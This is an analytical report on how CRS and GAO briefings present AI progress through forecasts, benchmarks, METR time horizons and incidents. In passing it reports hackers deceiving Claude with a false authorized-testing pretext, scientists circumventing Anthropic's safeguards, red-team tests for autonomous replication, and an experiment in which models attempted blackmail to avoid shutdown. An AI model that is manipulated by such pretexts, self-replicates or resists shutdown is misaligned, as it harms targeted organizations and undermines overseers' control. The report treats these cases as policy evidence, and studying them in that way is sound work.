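There are also good reasons to distrust the numbers. The AI Impacts estimate moved by 13 years between two surveys taken about a year apart. Researchers who build AI systems may have no special skill at predicting AI progress, and those with strong views about AGI may be more likely to respond to surveys. If a CRS paper gives a year for AGI, speakers at hearings will probably repeat it without the definition of AGI or the range of estimates.

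The 2024 primer's only statement about timing is that general AI "may never exist", which a busy reader could easily take to mean that it is a remote possibility. The institute's panel would disagree, since it put the chance of general AI before 2100 at 80%. A member of Congress who finds no survey in a CRS paper may also rely on the dates that company executives give in interviews.

It is probably better to give the number with its definition and range. An analyst could do this in about 40 words, which would fit even in a two-page In Focus: *In a 2023 survey, 2,778 AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047 and a 10% chance by 2027. For the automation of every occupation, they gave a 50% chance by 2116.*

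CRS could also avoid the argument about AGI by citing forecasts for particular tasks. Sandkühler and colleagues also asked about such tasks, and their respondents gave at least a 50% chance that AI would be able to build a payment processing site by 2028. Members could check that forecast in 2028 without agreeing on what general AI is.

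## Benchmarks and incidents in CRS products

Since 2023, CRS analysts have mostly described AI progress through measurements and past events, such as test scores, model sizes and reported misuse. Many of the scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. This evidence is easier to check than a forecast, but it describes existing systems, which newer ones have often replaced by the time a member of Congress reads about them.

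### The generative AI briefing in 2023 and 2025

Laurie Harris's two-page overview of generative AI for the Congressional Research Service, IF12426, has gone through at least five versions. The first, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), came out on June 9, 2023, about three months after GPT-4. Version 5, *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), is dated April 2, 2025. Neither mentions AGI or forecasts what AI systems will be able to do.

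| Subject | June 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Term for unexpected abilities | "Capability overhang" | "Emergent abilities" |
| Evidence of progress | GPT-3's translations, GPT-4's exam scores | Stanford's AI Index for 2024 |
| Size of recent models | Hundreds of billions of parameters | Hundreds of billions or trillions |
| Gain over older models | "Drastically improved" | "Improved" |
| Newest systems | GPT-4 and rival chatbots | Reasoning models, and models that combine text, images, audio and video |
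| Evidence of errors | OpenAI's warning about GPT-4 | The same warning, plus mistakes in legal work |

In 2023, Harris wrote for the Congressional Research Service that GPT-3 could translate English into French after seeing few or no examples, and did so better than earlier models built for translation. Harris also wrote that GPT-4 had improved on simulated graduate and professional exams.

She replaced these examples in 2025 with two quotations from Stanford's AI Index, which compiles measures of AI research, performance and use. According to the index, language models "have surpassed human performance on traditional English-language benchmarks," and their rapid advance has created a need for more comprehensive tests. The first quotation is about test results, which is a narrower claim than saying that machines now handle English better than people do. A model can beat people on a test and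 still fail at ordinary work that the test leaves out.

Version 5 also added a discussion of reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before they answer. Harris quoted OpenAI, which sells these models, to describe how they do this. She added that they "still frequently make mistakes" and linked to a *Time* article about basic errors in an OpenAI demonstration, but showing that mistakes are frequent would require an error rate. The Congressional Research Service briefing also repeats OpenAI's warning that GPT-4 is "not fully reliable," although by then GPT-4 was two years old and OpenAI had released several newer models.

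### Overhang and emergence

Harris defined "capability overhang" in June 2023 as "hidden capabilities that their developers and users did not anticipate" and that emerge as models grow larger. In an August 2023 report for the Congressional Research Service, she instead defined it as hidden capabilities that researchers "have not uncovered or thought to test for yet." Her 2025 definition of "emergent abilities" is the same as her June 2023 definition of overhang, without the word "hidden."

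The two terms usually mean different things. An overhang is an ability that a model already has but nobody has found. For example, a chatbot might solve harder mathematics problems than it did a few months earlier because its users have learned to ask for step-by-step working, even though the model has not changed. An emergent ability is one that larger models have and smaller ones lack. The definition from August 2023 describes an overhang, while the one from June mostly describes emergence, so Harris's change of term in 2025 was probably a correction.

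The difference affects how well anyone can predict what AI will do. If models have an overhang, today's scores understate what they can do, and more thorough testing would reveal more. If abilities emerge with size, even perfect tests of today's models may not be enough to predict what the next one can do, and its abilities may be unknown until its developer has trained it. A member of Congress worried about overhang might fund more testing of models already on the market, while one worried about emergence would want the government to test each new model before its release.

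The way a benchmark is scored can also make a model's ability appear to jump suddenly. Suppose a problem takes ten steps and a model gets credit only if every step is right. If its errors are independent, a model that gets 50% of steps right will solve about 0.1% of the problems. At 80% per step it will solve 11%, and at 95% it will solve 60%. The model has improved steadily at the steps, but its score makes it look as if it has suddenly acquired a new ability. Researchers could have anticipated the jump by scoring each step separately.

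The Congressional Research Service briefing links the term to a March 2023 article in *Quanta Magazine* about unpredictable abilities. It reports that larger models have surprised their developers but does not discuss whether better measurement could have prevented some of the surprise.

### The "marginal" improvement of 2023

A reader could cite the August 2023 overview (R47644) as evidence of either slow or fast AI progress. In one sentence, Harris quoted that year's AI Index as saying both that yearly improvement on many benchmarks "continues to be marginal" and that AI models "are starting to rapidly accelerate scientific progress." The report's examples of this acceleration are from 2022, when researchers used AI in work on hydrogen fusion and to generate new antibodies. On the next page, Harris quoted the index again on abilities "unimagined a decade ago."

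METR's time horizons are one way to test the line about marginal improvement. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and estimates the task length at which a model has a 50% chance of success. The table includes three models from Anthropic, which develops Claude.

| Model | Date | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes |
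| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | March 2026 | At least 16 hours |

The first three figures come from METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026. METR corrected its method that March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. The horizon still grew by a factor of more than 200 in three years, or roughly sixfold a year.

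The AI Index line was probably accurate about the tests but a poor guide to the systems. It referred to many established benchmarks, and a model that already scores 95% on a test can gain at most five more points. The passage from the 2024 edition that Harris quoted in version 5, about the need for more comprehensive tests, suggests that models had largely outgrown the old ones. METR's tasks were hard enough to leave room for improvement. Harris quoted the line without mentioning that scores near a test's maximum can't rise much further, which most readers would not have guessed.

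METR now has the same problem. It says measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks, so its figures could soon level off even if the models keep improving.

### What a score says about next year's systems

A benchmark score shows that a system completed certain tasks under certain conditions, which can be enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something. The score is weak evidence of how the system would perform on work that differs from the test, and it can be too high if the model's training data included the questions. A 50% time horizon is also a low standard for many uses, since few employers would keep an assistant who failed half of the assigned tasks.

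Measuring how fast systems are improving takes a series of scores, and a forecast based on that series also needs an assumption about whether the trend will continue. In early 2025, METR estimated that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An analyst who started from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 60 minutes and assumed that pace would have predicted a horizon of a little over three hours by February 2026, but the actual figure was about 12 hours. METR later estimated a doubling time of 89 days for the period since 2024, and the same calculation with that estimate gives about 17 hours.

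So the trend forecast was too low by a factor of nearly four. It was still much better than assuming that models would not improve, as a reader is likely to do when a briefing gives only current scores.

### Pace and risk in the report on regulation

Harris's June 2025 Congressional Research Service report on regulating AI (R48555) does not mention AGI. The word "frontier" appears only in its notes, in the titles of a California bill and a research paper. The main reference to extreme risk is a quotation from Florence G'sell of Stanford's Cyber Policy Center, who argued that governments cannot wait for complete information because by then it may be too late to prevent "existential or unacceptable risk." Harris did not explain what an existential risk from AI would be or how likely anyone thinks it is.

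She told Congress several times that AI is developing rapidly, and she advised that regulation in such a period may need frequent revision. For evidence on performance, she quoted the 2025 AI Index, which found that the United States still led in producing top models but that China was "closing the performance gap." That finding compares the two countries and does not show how quickly either is improving.

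The Congressional Research Service report gives its best measure of the pace of AI development in a passage on legal thresholds. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report on certain models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Researchers estimated at the time that no model had used that much computing power, though GPT-4 was just under the threshold. By May 2025, one model, xAI's Grok-3, had passed it. Many models had passed 10^25, the level above which European Union law presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

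These figures show how quickly developers were increasing the computing power used for training, but not what the resulting models could do, since a better-designed model can outperform one trained with more computation. Harris cited them to explain the thresholds and did not estimate how many models would pass 10^26 in later years. A legislator drafting a similar threshold would want that estimate, because the number of companies the law covers would depend on how many models pass the threshold.

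### Cyberattacks and the Anthropic incident

CRS's papers on security cover incidents more than benchmarks. The table sorts the statements in three of them by whether they concern the past, present or future.

| Paper | Event that has happened | What AI can do now | What AI may do later | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents and cyberattacks, February 2026 | Espionage campaign in September 2025 | Work that normally takes a team of hackers | Let less sophisticated criminals run large attacks | Anthropic's report and a Pentagon contest |
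| AI and biosecurity, November 2026 | Scientists got around Anthropic's safeguards | Help design DNA sequences and drugs | Design dangerous DNA that current screening misses | Anthropic and a federal standards agency |
| Executive Order 14409, July 2026 | The government made Anthropic suspend access to a model | "Advanced cyber capabilities," without details | Uses in attack and defense that agencies are to assess | The order and other policy documents |

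On January 14, 2026, the Congressional Research Service issued Catherine Theohary and Kelley Sayler's paper on cyberattacks, which they revised on February 3. Their main example is a campaign that Anthropic detected in September 2025 and attributed to hackers backed by the Chinese state. The hackers got Claude to take part by falsely telling it that it worked for a cybersecurity firm carrying out authorized tests. According to Anthropic, the hackers automated 80% to 90% of the operation against about 30 organizations, while people made decisions such as which targets to attack.

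Theohary and Sayler called this the first documented cyberattack orchestrated by AI, but noted that some researchers doubt it was as successful or as autonomous as reported. They also wrote that the hackers targeted the code behind Claude. That is probably a misreading, since the hackers used an Anthropic product called Claude Code.

The Congressional Research Service (CRS) paper also has evidence on defense. In a 2024–2025 contest run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research funder, AI agents found and fixed flaws in real open-source software, in some cases faster than human teams. The contest is more like a benchmark than the espionage case is, because the organizers set the task and could check the results. CRS wrote that state-backed groups and less sophisticated criminals "could potentially" carry out large attacks with AI agents, but gave no date or probability.

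Legis1, a service that covers Congress, reports that CRS updated the paper again in July 2026. According to Legis1's summary, both kinds of attacker "could now" conduct large attacks. Theohary and Sayler may have strengthened the claim, or Legis1 may have done so when paraphrasing. The summary's only example of an attack is still the one from September 2025.

The February version also defines AGI in one sentence, as a theoretical form of AI "capable of human-level cognition." Sayler used the same phrase in 2024 to explain what policymakers mean by AI in general. The definition appears because the defense authorization act for 2026 told the Secretary of Defense to create an AI Futures Steering Committee. According to the Congressional Research Service, the committee must analyze the "forecasted trajectory" of models that could enable AGI, over several time horizons, and report to the congressional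 defense committees by January 31, 2027.

### Biosecurity, four months apart

The wording of Todd Kuiken's CRS briefing *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (IF13269, 2026) became more definite within four months. In the first version, dated July 16, Kuiken wrote that AI "could be used" with biological design tools to develop drugs, and he referred to "potential capabilities." By November 16, the text read that AI "is being used" in this way, and the word "potential" had been removed.

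Kuiken more likely changed the sentence because it was overcautious than because AI had become able to design drugs that summer. In both versions, he also wrote that researchers were already using AI to design chemical structures for drug discovery.

In November he also cut the July version's quotation from Jennifer Doudna, a Nobel laureate in chemistry, who had said in a June 2026 interview that innovation was "still really in the domain of human beings right now." He did not replace her with another named sceptic, though the paper still notes that some people downplay what AI can currently do in biology.

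The new evidence in November was Anthropic's September 2026 report on people who got around the safeguards on its models. Some of those safeguards block users from certain parts of the world. Anthropic described the people as working scientists and did not claim that they meant harm. The incident shows that determined users could get past the controls, but it is weak evidence about whether AI could help an amateur make a weapon, because these users already had scientific training.

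Kuiken also introduced the term "uplift," meaning an increase in a person's knowledge or skills from using a model. Researchers could measure it by comparing how people with and without AI perform the same laboratory task. The Congressional Research Service paper cites no such experiment and no benchmark.

The paper's most specific warning about capability comes from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which said that current screening tools might not detect dangerous DNA sequences designed by AI. Kuiken cautioned that someone would still have to make and test a design to find out whether it works. A model can therefore get better at producing designs without making the laboratory work any easier.

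### A secret test for frontier models

On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which makes a benchmark part of federal policy. Under the order, the National Security Agency and other agencies must develop a classified process for testing what AI models can do in cyber operations. The results determine whether a system is a "covered frontier model." Under a separate voluntary process, companies can give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they release it to other trusted partners, such as critical infrastructure companies.

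Chris Jaikaran and colleagues noted in their July 9 paper for the Congressional Research Service that the order left that term undefined. The order gave agencies until August 1 to define it. The definition will probably be a score, or a set of scores, above which the agencies consider a model dangerous enough to examine. Until the agencies settle on a definition, neither Congress nor a developer can tell how many models the policy covers.

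Keeping such a test secret prevents developers from training a model on its questions, and publishing it could teach attackers new methods. But outside researchers cannot check whether a secret test measures anything useful, and CRS could not report classified scores in a public briefing.

A cyber benchmark measures danger more directly than the computing threshold in Biden's order, which Trump revoked in January 2025. However, a developer can estimate the computing power before training a model but can learn the benchmark score only afterwards. The government also needs access to a model to test it, and developers may refuse. Jaikaran and colleagues warned CRS readers of gaps in coverage if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the risks.

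The agencies will also have to update the test. The policy will eventually cover ordinary products if the passing score stays the same while models improve, but if the agencies raise it each year so that only the best models pass, a model that was dangerous enough to examine in 2026 might not be examined in 2028. The CRS paper does not discuss this choice, though it notes that the order leaves the resources and responsibilities for developing the benchmark unclear.

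### How quickly the briefings age

Jaikaran and colleagues published their paper 23 days before the deadline for defining "covered frontier model." If the agencies met that deadline, one of the paper's main criticisms was out of date by then. Five of the order's other tasks were due on July 2, a week before publication. The Congressional Research Service lists the deadlines but does not report whether agencies met them.

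New policies also made the biosecurity briefing out of date. In July, Kuiken wrote that the Congressional Research Service had been unable to determine whether the White House had replaced two older biosecurity policies. His revision of November 16 described a policy on high-risk research that the White House had issued in July and another, dated November 5, on screening DNA orders.

Benchmark evidence can go out of date without any such event to prompt a revision. The AI Index comes out each spring and largely covers the year before, so the 2024 edition cited in version 5 of IF12426 mostly describes models from 2023. The 2025 edition came out the same month as version 5. Version 5 also names Claude 3.7 Sonnet as an example of a reasoning model. Ten months later, Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon about 12 times as long as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's.

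IF12426 was still in the CRS catalogue of AI products on November 20, 2026. Its position below two papers with higher numbers suggests that the April 2025 text was still current. If so, staff who consulted it then on AI performance would have read about test results from roughly three years earlier.

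## What GAO's technology assessments and spotlights say about future capability

GAO published three technology assessments of generative AI at the request of Senators Gary Peters and Edward Markey: *Generative AI Technologies and Their Commercial Applications* (GAO-24-106946, June 2024), *Generative AI Training, Development, and Deployment Considerations* (GAO-25-107651, October 2024) and *Generative AI's Environmental and Human Effects* (GAO-25-107172, April 2025). They mostly describe existing systems. The two 2024 assessments and GAO's September 2025 spotlight on AI agents do not mention AGI. The spotlight gives a year for something AI might do, but the two assessments do not.

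| Product | Statement closest to a forecast | Whose view | Year given |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2024 assessment | Generative AI may dramatically increase productivity and displace workers | GAO | None |
| June 2024 assessment | Larger models may have abilities that smaller ones do not predict | GAO, with a caveat from some experts | None |
| June 2024 assessment | It may be hard to keep increasing computing power at the current rate | GAO | None |
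| June 2024 assessment | AI may manage investments without much human involvement | Published literature, which GAO did not check | None |
| April 2025 assessment | Generative AI could revolutionize entire industries | GAO | None |
| AI agents spotlight, September 2025 | More agentic AI will do more complex tasks in more fields | GAO | None |
| AI agents spotlight, September 2025 | Agents may make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions | "One organization" | 2028 |

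### Eight companies and some unnamed experts

For both 2024 assessments, GAO interviewed representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Stability AI. GAO chose them from the companies that had promised the White House in 2023 to manage the risks of AI. That group left out Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, which later became the subject of a CRS paper. All eight companies had products to sell, so GAO needed other sources to check their claims.

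For the June 2024 assessment, GAO staff searched for government reports, conference papers and scholarly articles published from 2022 to 2024 to define terms, explain the technology and find possible uses. They chose to cover software engineering, business, education and health care based on how much the search found on each. This is a reasonable way to plan a short overview, but researchers may write a lot about a use long before AI can do it well.

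Both assessments also cite "an expert" or "experts" without naming them. GAO sent a draft of the October 2024 assessment to "selected subject matter experts" for comment, but it did not publish their names or explain how it chose them. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an opinion came from an independent academic or someone with a stake in the industry.

GAO did not publish its interview questions either. In describing its methods, it mentions the companies' models, products and services, and how the companies protect sensitive data. It does not mention asking what the next models would be able to do, although the companies probably knew more about that than anyone else GAO could have asked.

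### What the developers withheld

The developers told GAO little about their training data beyond what they had already published. Many said the data came from public information on the internet. They did not describe their datasets in detail or disclose how much copyrighted material they had used, and they said the data were proprietary. One expert told GAO that companies had become less open about training data over time.

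This secrecy makes AI progress harder to forecast. In June 2024, GAO wrote that models generally perform better when they are larger and when developers train them on more or better data. To estimate from that pattern what the next model could do, an outsider would need to know how much data the developer used for the current one and how much more it could get.

GAO warned in October that test questions can leak into a model's training data, which makes test scores harder to trust because the model may repeat memorized answers instead of working them out. Only someone who can search the training data can check for this directly.

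GAO also wrote that it "did not evaluate the efficacy" of the safety practices the companies described. It could not have evaluated some of them, because the companies did not explain in detail how they select and filter their data. GAO can request records from federal agencies it audits, but these companies were presumably free to decline such requests.

### Possible uses that GAO did not check

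The June 2024 assessment has a section on what generative AI might do in the four industries. According to GAO, AI might:

- write software, convert it from one programming language to another, and test it
- help people without programming skills to build prototypes
- write financial reports from past accounts
- manage investments "without significant human involvement"
- grade students' work and comment on their essays
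- analyze patient data and advise health care professionals on treatment

GAO took these uses from its literature search and added that it "did not independently confirm these capabilities or assess the maturity of these applications." It therefore gave Congress a list that mixed uses that were already common with others that may have been years away. GAO also cited an expert who said that many generative AI products need trained staff to supervise them, but it did not discuss how that fits with AI managing investments largely on its own.

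Another part of the same assessment shows that some of these "potential" uses already existed. A table of 25 models, current as of April 2024, lists seven as able to turn text into computer code. A few pages later, GAO wrote that generative AI "has the potential to generate new software." The table probably undercounts the models with this ability. It omits the ability for Anthropic's Claude 3 and Meta's Code Llama, although both could turn text into code and Meta built Code Llama for that purpose. GAO compiled the table from public information and did not test the models.

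### Scale and surprise

GAO came closer to explaining how AI might improve when it described the computing power used to train models. According to the June 2024 assessment, training one large model may take tens of thousands of processors running for months and can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. GAO wrote that developers may struggle to sustain the current growth in computing power because of cost, limited chip supply and the difficulty of coordinating so many processors. It added that companies were trying to solve these problems by designing specialized chips and making more of them.

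Together with GAO's statement that larger models generally perform better, this suggests that AI will probably keep improving while companies can pay for more computing power, and may slow down if they cannot. GAO did not draw that conclusion or estimate how long the growth could last. Such an estimate would have been useful to a legislator deciding on subsidies or export controls for chips.

GAO also wrote that larger models may have "emergent" abilities that nobody could predict by extrapolating from smaller ones, and that these may go unnoticed until a developer has finished or released the model. In an endnote on the last page of the 13-page document, it added that some experts attribute the apparent emergence to the choice of metrics. CRS's briefing on generative AI left out this objection. The objection matters enough for forecasting that GAO should have put it somewhere more prominent.

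GAO defined frontier models as the most advanced foundation models and wrote that they may pose greater risks "related to fact checking or contextual awareness" than other foundation models. This description was mild, since developers were also testing their models for much more serious dangers.

### Tests without results

GAO covered those dangers four months later. Several developers told GAO that their red teams, which attack a model to find its flaws, also test in areas related to cyberattacks and to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. They also test for autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself to other computers and keeps running without human help.

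The October 2024 assessment does not report how any model performed on these tests. A member of Congress could learn from it that companies thought the dangers worth testing for, but not whether any model had come close to posing them. Some results were already public, such as OpenAI's September 2024 rating of its new o1 models as a "medium" risk for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats.

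GAO treated ordinary benchmarks the same way. It listed five, covering general reasoning, two kinds of mathematics, graduate-level questions and programming, but gave no scores. Anthropic had reported in June 2024 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored above 90% on two of the five, the grade-school mathematics test and the programming test. Those two tests could therefore show little further improvement, which readers could not tell from GAO's list alone.

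The assessment is more useful as a guide to reading what companies publish, including launch announcements. GAO noted that developers use benchmark results to highlight areas where their models beat competitors' models. It also wrote that developers may not advertise their models' limitations and "instead focus on capabilities and improvements" when they release new versions.

The October assessment does not forecast what AI will be able to do. The closest it comes is a statement that attackers are "constantly looking for methods to circumvent model safeguards." Experts GAO consulted said such attacks do not require advanced programming knowledge. GAO gave one example of progress in defense, taken from a developer's research paper, in which a malicious prompt worked on an older version of a model but the current version identified it as prohibited. One prompt does not show whether defenses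 are improving faster than attacks.

### Why GAO would not be definite in 2025

The April 2025 assessment was the most likely to need a view of future AI capability, because it deals with effects on people and the environment. Peters and Markey had asked GAO to assess the potential harms of generative AI and how to reduce them, according to *Senator Markey Applauds GAO's Report on the Environmental Impacts* (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2025). The size of many of those harms depends on what AI will be able to do. For instance, a system that makes frequent mistakes will probably replace fewer workers than a reliable one.

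In its 2025 summary, GAO wrote that generative AI "could revolutionize entire industries" and may dramatically increase productivity in the nearer term, which GAO did not define. Ten months earlier, GAO had referred to "excitement and debate" about whether the technology could do this. GAO did not mention a debate in the 2025 sentence, but cautioned in the next one that the benefits and risks are "unknown or unclear."

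GAO highlighted five risks and challenges for people, including unsafe systems that give inaccurate information or enable malicious behavior. It explained that it could not be definite about them because the technology is "rapidly evolving" and companies keep some important technical details secret. It also said that estimates of the technology's effects vary widely because data are lacking. The trade publication MeriTalk quoted that warning in its account of the assessment.

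Researchers can measure how fast AI is changing and publish a range, so rapid change is a good reason to avoid giving Congress a single confident prediction but a weaker reason to give none. METR had published such a measurement a month earlier, with a doubling time of seven months. That turned out to be too slow, but it would have prepared Congress better than saying only that AI was changing "rapidly."

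Secrecy is a different kind of obstacle, because Congress could remove part of it by requiring companies to disclose more. GAO set out six policy options in the 2025 assessment:

| Area | Option | Example | Drawback GAO noted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Environment | Keep current policy | Continue improving hardware and algorithms | May not fill the gaps in knowledge |
| Environment | Improve data collection and reporting | Developers report energy use, water use and model details | Companies may regard the information as proprietary |
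| Environment | Encourage innovation | Researchers make models that use fewer resources | Industry may wait until it understands the costs |
| People | Keep current policy | Continue government efforts already under way | May not address problems specific to generative AI |
| People | Encourage the use of AI frameworks | Developers write rules for acceptable use | Reviews may be insufficient, costly and slow |
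| People | Share best practices and set standards | Industry decides where standards would help most | Consensus takes time and resources |

The reporting option is in the environmental half of GAO's table. GAO blamed secrecy for its uncertainty about the risks to people, but none of its three options for those risks would have developers report technical information. GAO did suggest that frameworks could increase public transparency, but this is a much weaker remedy because a company can adopt a framework and still withhold the results of its tests for dangerous capabilities.

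None of GAO's options includes estimating future capability, for example by funding regular forecasts or an independent series of tests. The senators had asked about harms, so GAO may have considered such estimates outside its task.

### Counting what agencies use now

GAO's evidence is stronger when it counts existing projects. Its July 2025 audit (GAO-25-107653) of 11 federal agencies' AI inventories found that reported uses of generative AI had risen from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024. GAO staff looked for duplicate and missing entries, confirmed with the agencies which projects used generative AI, and judged the data reliable enough for a general overview. They had not made similar checks on the possible uses listed in June 2024.

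The count also includes uses that agencies were still planning or developing. For 84 of the 282 uses, an agency had only identified a need and written down the requirements, and agencies were still buying or developing another 75, so more than half had not reached testing. GAO disclosed all of this, along with a change in reporting rules that lowered two agencies' totals for all AI.

A ninefold increase in one year is poor evidence of how quickly AI is improving. An agency might start using a chatbot because its lawyers have approved it, even if the chatbot has not changed. Officials at 10 of 12 agencies told GAO that existing federal policies, such as those on privacy, could hinder adoption. AI could therefore improve a great deal before agencies used it much.

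### How the spotlights judge maturity

GAO's spotlights usually include a short answer to the question "How mature is it?" The best answers identify a specific problem that engineers have yet to solve, so a reader can check a few years later whether they have solved it. In a September 2023 spotlight on drone swarms, partly reproduced in its 2025 account of its services, GAO wrote that tracking several drones in uncontrolled environments was still a significant challenge.

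In its June 2023 spotlight on generative AI (GAO-23-106782), GAO described the systems as not cognitive and lacking human judgment. It used almost the same words in its July 2025 audit, by which time developers had released models that reason through a problem in steps. The description may still be right, but it is hard to check because GAO did not explain what a system would have to do to count as cognitive. Readers therefore cannot tell whether the description will ever stop being true or what work this limitation prevents AI from doing.

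The agents spotlight (GAO-25-108519) gives much more specific evidence. GAO wrote that agents were limited to specific purposes, such as software development and autonomous vehicles. This in effect reclassified the self-driving car, which GAO had used as an example of general AI in 2020, as narrow AI. But the claim about agents as a whole was already doubtful when GAO published the spotlight on September 10, 2025. That July, OpenAI had released an agent that could browse websites, fill in forms and prepare spreadsheets and presentations.

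One of the spotlight's key takeaways is GAO's own forecast that AI "will be able to accomplish more complex tasks" in various fields as it becomes more agentic. GAO wrote "will" rather than "could" and gave no date. The forecast is partly true by definition, because GAO describes agentic AI as AI that can plan and act toward a goal when the user has not spelled out the steps. The rest seems to come from the section on maturity, where GAO wrote that developers are working on agents that "will accomplish tasks across various fields." Readers who stop at the takeaways will not know that GAO's prediction began as the developers' goal.

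The forecast for 2028 is also difficult to assess. GAO attributed it to "one organization," but the figure and most of the wording match a 2024 forecast by Gartner, a company that sells research and advice to businesses. Gartner predicted that AI agents would make at least 15% of day-to-day work decisions by 2028, up from none in 2024. GAO changed Gartner's "will" to "may" and did not explain what counts as a decision. If approving a routine refund counts, agents could reach 15% quickly without being able to do anything difficult.

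GAO also mentioned a test in which AI agents "tried to blackmail humans to avoid being shut down." This was most likely an experiment that Anthropic reported in mid-2025, in which its researchers gave models access to a fictional company's email and left them few other ways to avoid being replaced. GAO did not mention that the scenario was artificial. The experiment is evidence that models can behave this way under pressure, but it did not measure how often they would do so at a real company.

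The spotlight ends with three questions for policymakers:

- how to evaluate agents before using them
- how to monitor them afterwards
- what they will mean for the workforce

All three of GAO's questions are sensible, but the answers depend partly on how quickly agents improve, which GAO did not ask about. If agents can soon work unsupervised for days, for example, monitoring that requires a person to approve each step will no longer be practical.

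GAO's *Malicious Use of Generative AI* (GAO-26-108695), a spotlight from December 15, 2025, makes a narrower claim. GAO wrote that "no current generative AI systems are immune" to misuse, even with safeguards, and that attackers have many effective techniques. GAO had reached much the same conclusion in October 2024. Safeguards may still have improved in those 14 months, because a model that fails against one attack in a thousand is no more "immune" than one that fails against half of them. Measuring the success rates of the same attacks over time would show whether the defenses were getting better.

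### The study behind the 30% figure

The agents spotlight includes one performance figure. GAO wrote that the best agent tested in one study could complete only "about 30 percent of software development tasks" on its own. GAO did not name the study, and the spotlight's only reference is to an October 2024 report by Helen Toner and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology.

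The figure most likely comes from TheAgentCompany, a benchmark that Frank Xu and colleagues, many of them at Carnegie Mellon University, first published in December 2024. Their paper describes the results in terms very close to GAO's. The researchers built a simulated software company with websites for storing code, sharing files, managing projects and chatting, and gave agents 175 tasks like those an employee might receive. Some tasks required the agent to get information from simulated colleagues, which were also language models.

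The researchers divided each task into checkpoints, so an agent could earn partial credit. In the first version of the paper, the best agent completed 24% of the tasks. In a later version, an agent using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed about 30% and scored about 39% with partial credit.

If this is the right study, GAO misdescribed it. The tasks came from a simulated software company, but fewer than half were software engineering. The others included project management, personnel work, finance and administration. The agents did especially badly at some of the finance and administrative tasks, perhaps because developers had put more effort into training models to write code. The 30% figure is therefore better evidence about office work in general than about programming.

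This difference matters because agents were doing much better on other programming tests. In August 2025, a month before the spotlight came out, OpenAI reported that GPT-5 had solved about 75% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bugs from open-source software. The bugs and their solutions were public, so models may have seen some of the answers in training, the kind of leak GAO had warned about in 2024. Even so, a reader who saw only the 30% figure would have underestimated how well agents could program.

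The figure was also going out of date quickly. Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, about six months before the spotlight, and METR's time horizon for the best models more than tripled between August 2025 and February 2026. METR uses different tasks, so nobody can convert its results into a new score on TheAgentCompany. Agents very probably improved on office work too, though perhaps by less.

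GAO did warn that the spotlight is "subject to revision based on continued advances in science and technology." But the warning is in small print at the end. A date and a model's name next to the figure would have helped more: *In early 2025, the best agent tested, which used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed about 30% of 175 office tasks without help.*

### Looking further ahead

GAO has a foresight series for longer-range questions, and the series may later cover the long-term future of AI. Its first report, *On the Horizon* (GAO-25-107542, November 2024), covers three trends in science and technology that could affect society.

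In GAO's March 2025 account of its services, the head of its science and technology team and its chief scientist wrote that AI "could transform virtually all sectors of American life." If they are right, it would help Congress to know roughly how soon this might happen and how much experts disagree about it.

GAO could ask the kind of outside experts it already consults, including people from the companies it interviewed for the generative AI assessments, when AI will be able to do certain jobs without supervision. Each expert could give the years by which they think the chance will reach 10%, 50% and 90%. GAO could then publish the full range of answers with the experts' names and affiliations, and repeat the survey every year or two to see whose forecasts had been accurate.

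The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee is due to report to Congress in January 2027, but its report will focus on military questions and may not be public. A GAO forecast could also cover civilian work, and every member of Congress could read it.

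## Company claims and executives' statements in CRS products

CRS analysts usually quote AI companies for facts the companies are best placed to know, such as what a model cost to train or why a company refused a military use. Executives also predict what AI will be able to do and by when, sometimes in testimony to Congress. No such prediction appears in CRS's 2023 overview of AI, its July 2025 briefing on DeepSeek, or the 2026 versions of three papers discussed below, two on Anthropic and one on competition.

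### Calls for regulation in 2023

In the August 2023 overview (R47644), Laurie Harris of the Congressional Research Service wrote that industry had "echoed calls for regulation." Her only company example was a set of recommendations by Google. She also quoted the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, which warned that a failure to regulate AI would harm the economy. She relied on White House documents for the voluntary safety commitments that seven AI companies made that July. She quoted no executives.

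Harris also reported the view that technology firms want rules that protect their own interests. She cited a *Wired* article from January 2020, almost three years before ChatGPT came out, so the article could not have been about what the companies asked for in 2023.

On July 25, 2023, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee that within two to three years AI might enable many more people to carry out large biological attacks. Harris's report came out ten days later, so the hearing may have been too late for her to include. She quoted March 2023 testimony by Jason Matheny, president of the think tank RAND, who also warned of AI-designed biological weapons. In the passage she quoted, he did not say when AI might be able to design them.

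### How Harris marked DeepSeek's claims

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, attracted worldwide attention in January 2025 with its V3 and R1 models. When Harris wrote the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (IF13051) that July, she had to rely heavily on the company's own account because DeepSeek had released its models but not its training code or complete training data.

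| Wording | What Harris applied it to |
|---|---|
| "According to the company's reporting" | V3's test scores, comparable to those of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| "DeepSeek reports" | New model designs and training methods |
| "DeepSeek claims" | Use of less powerful chips and less money than American companies |
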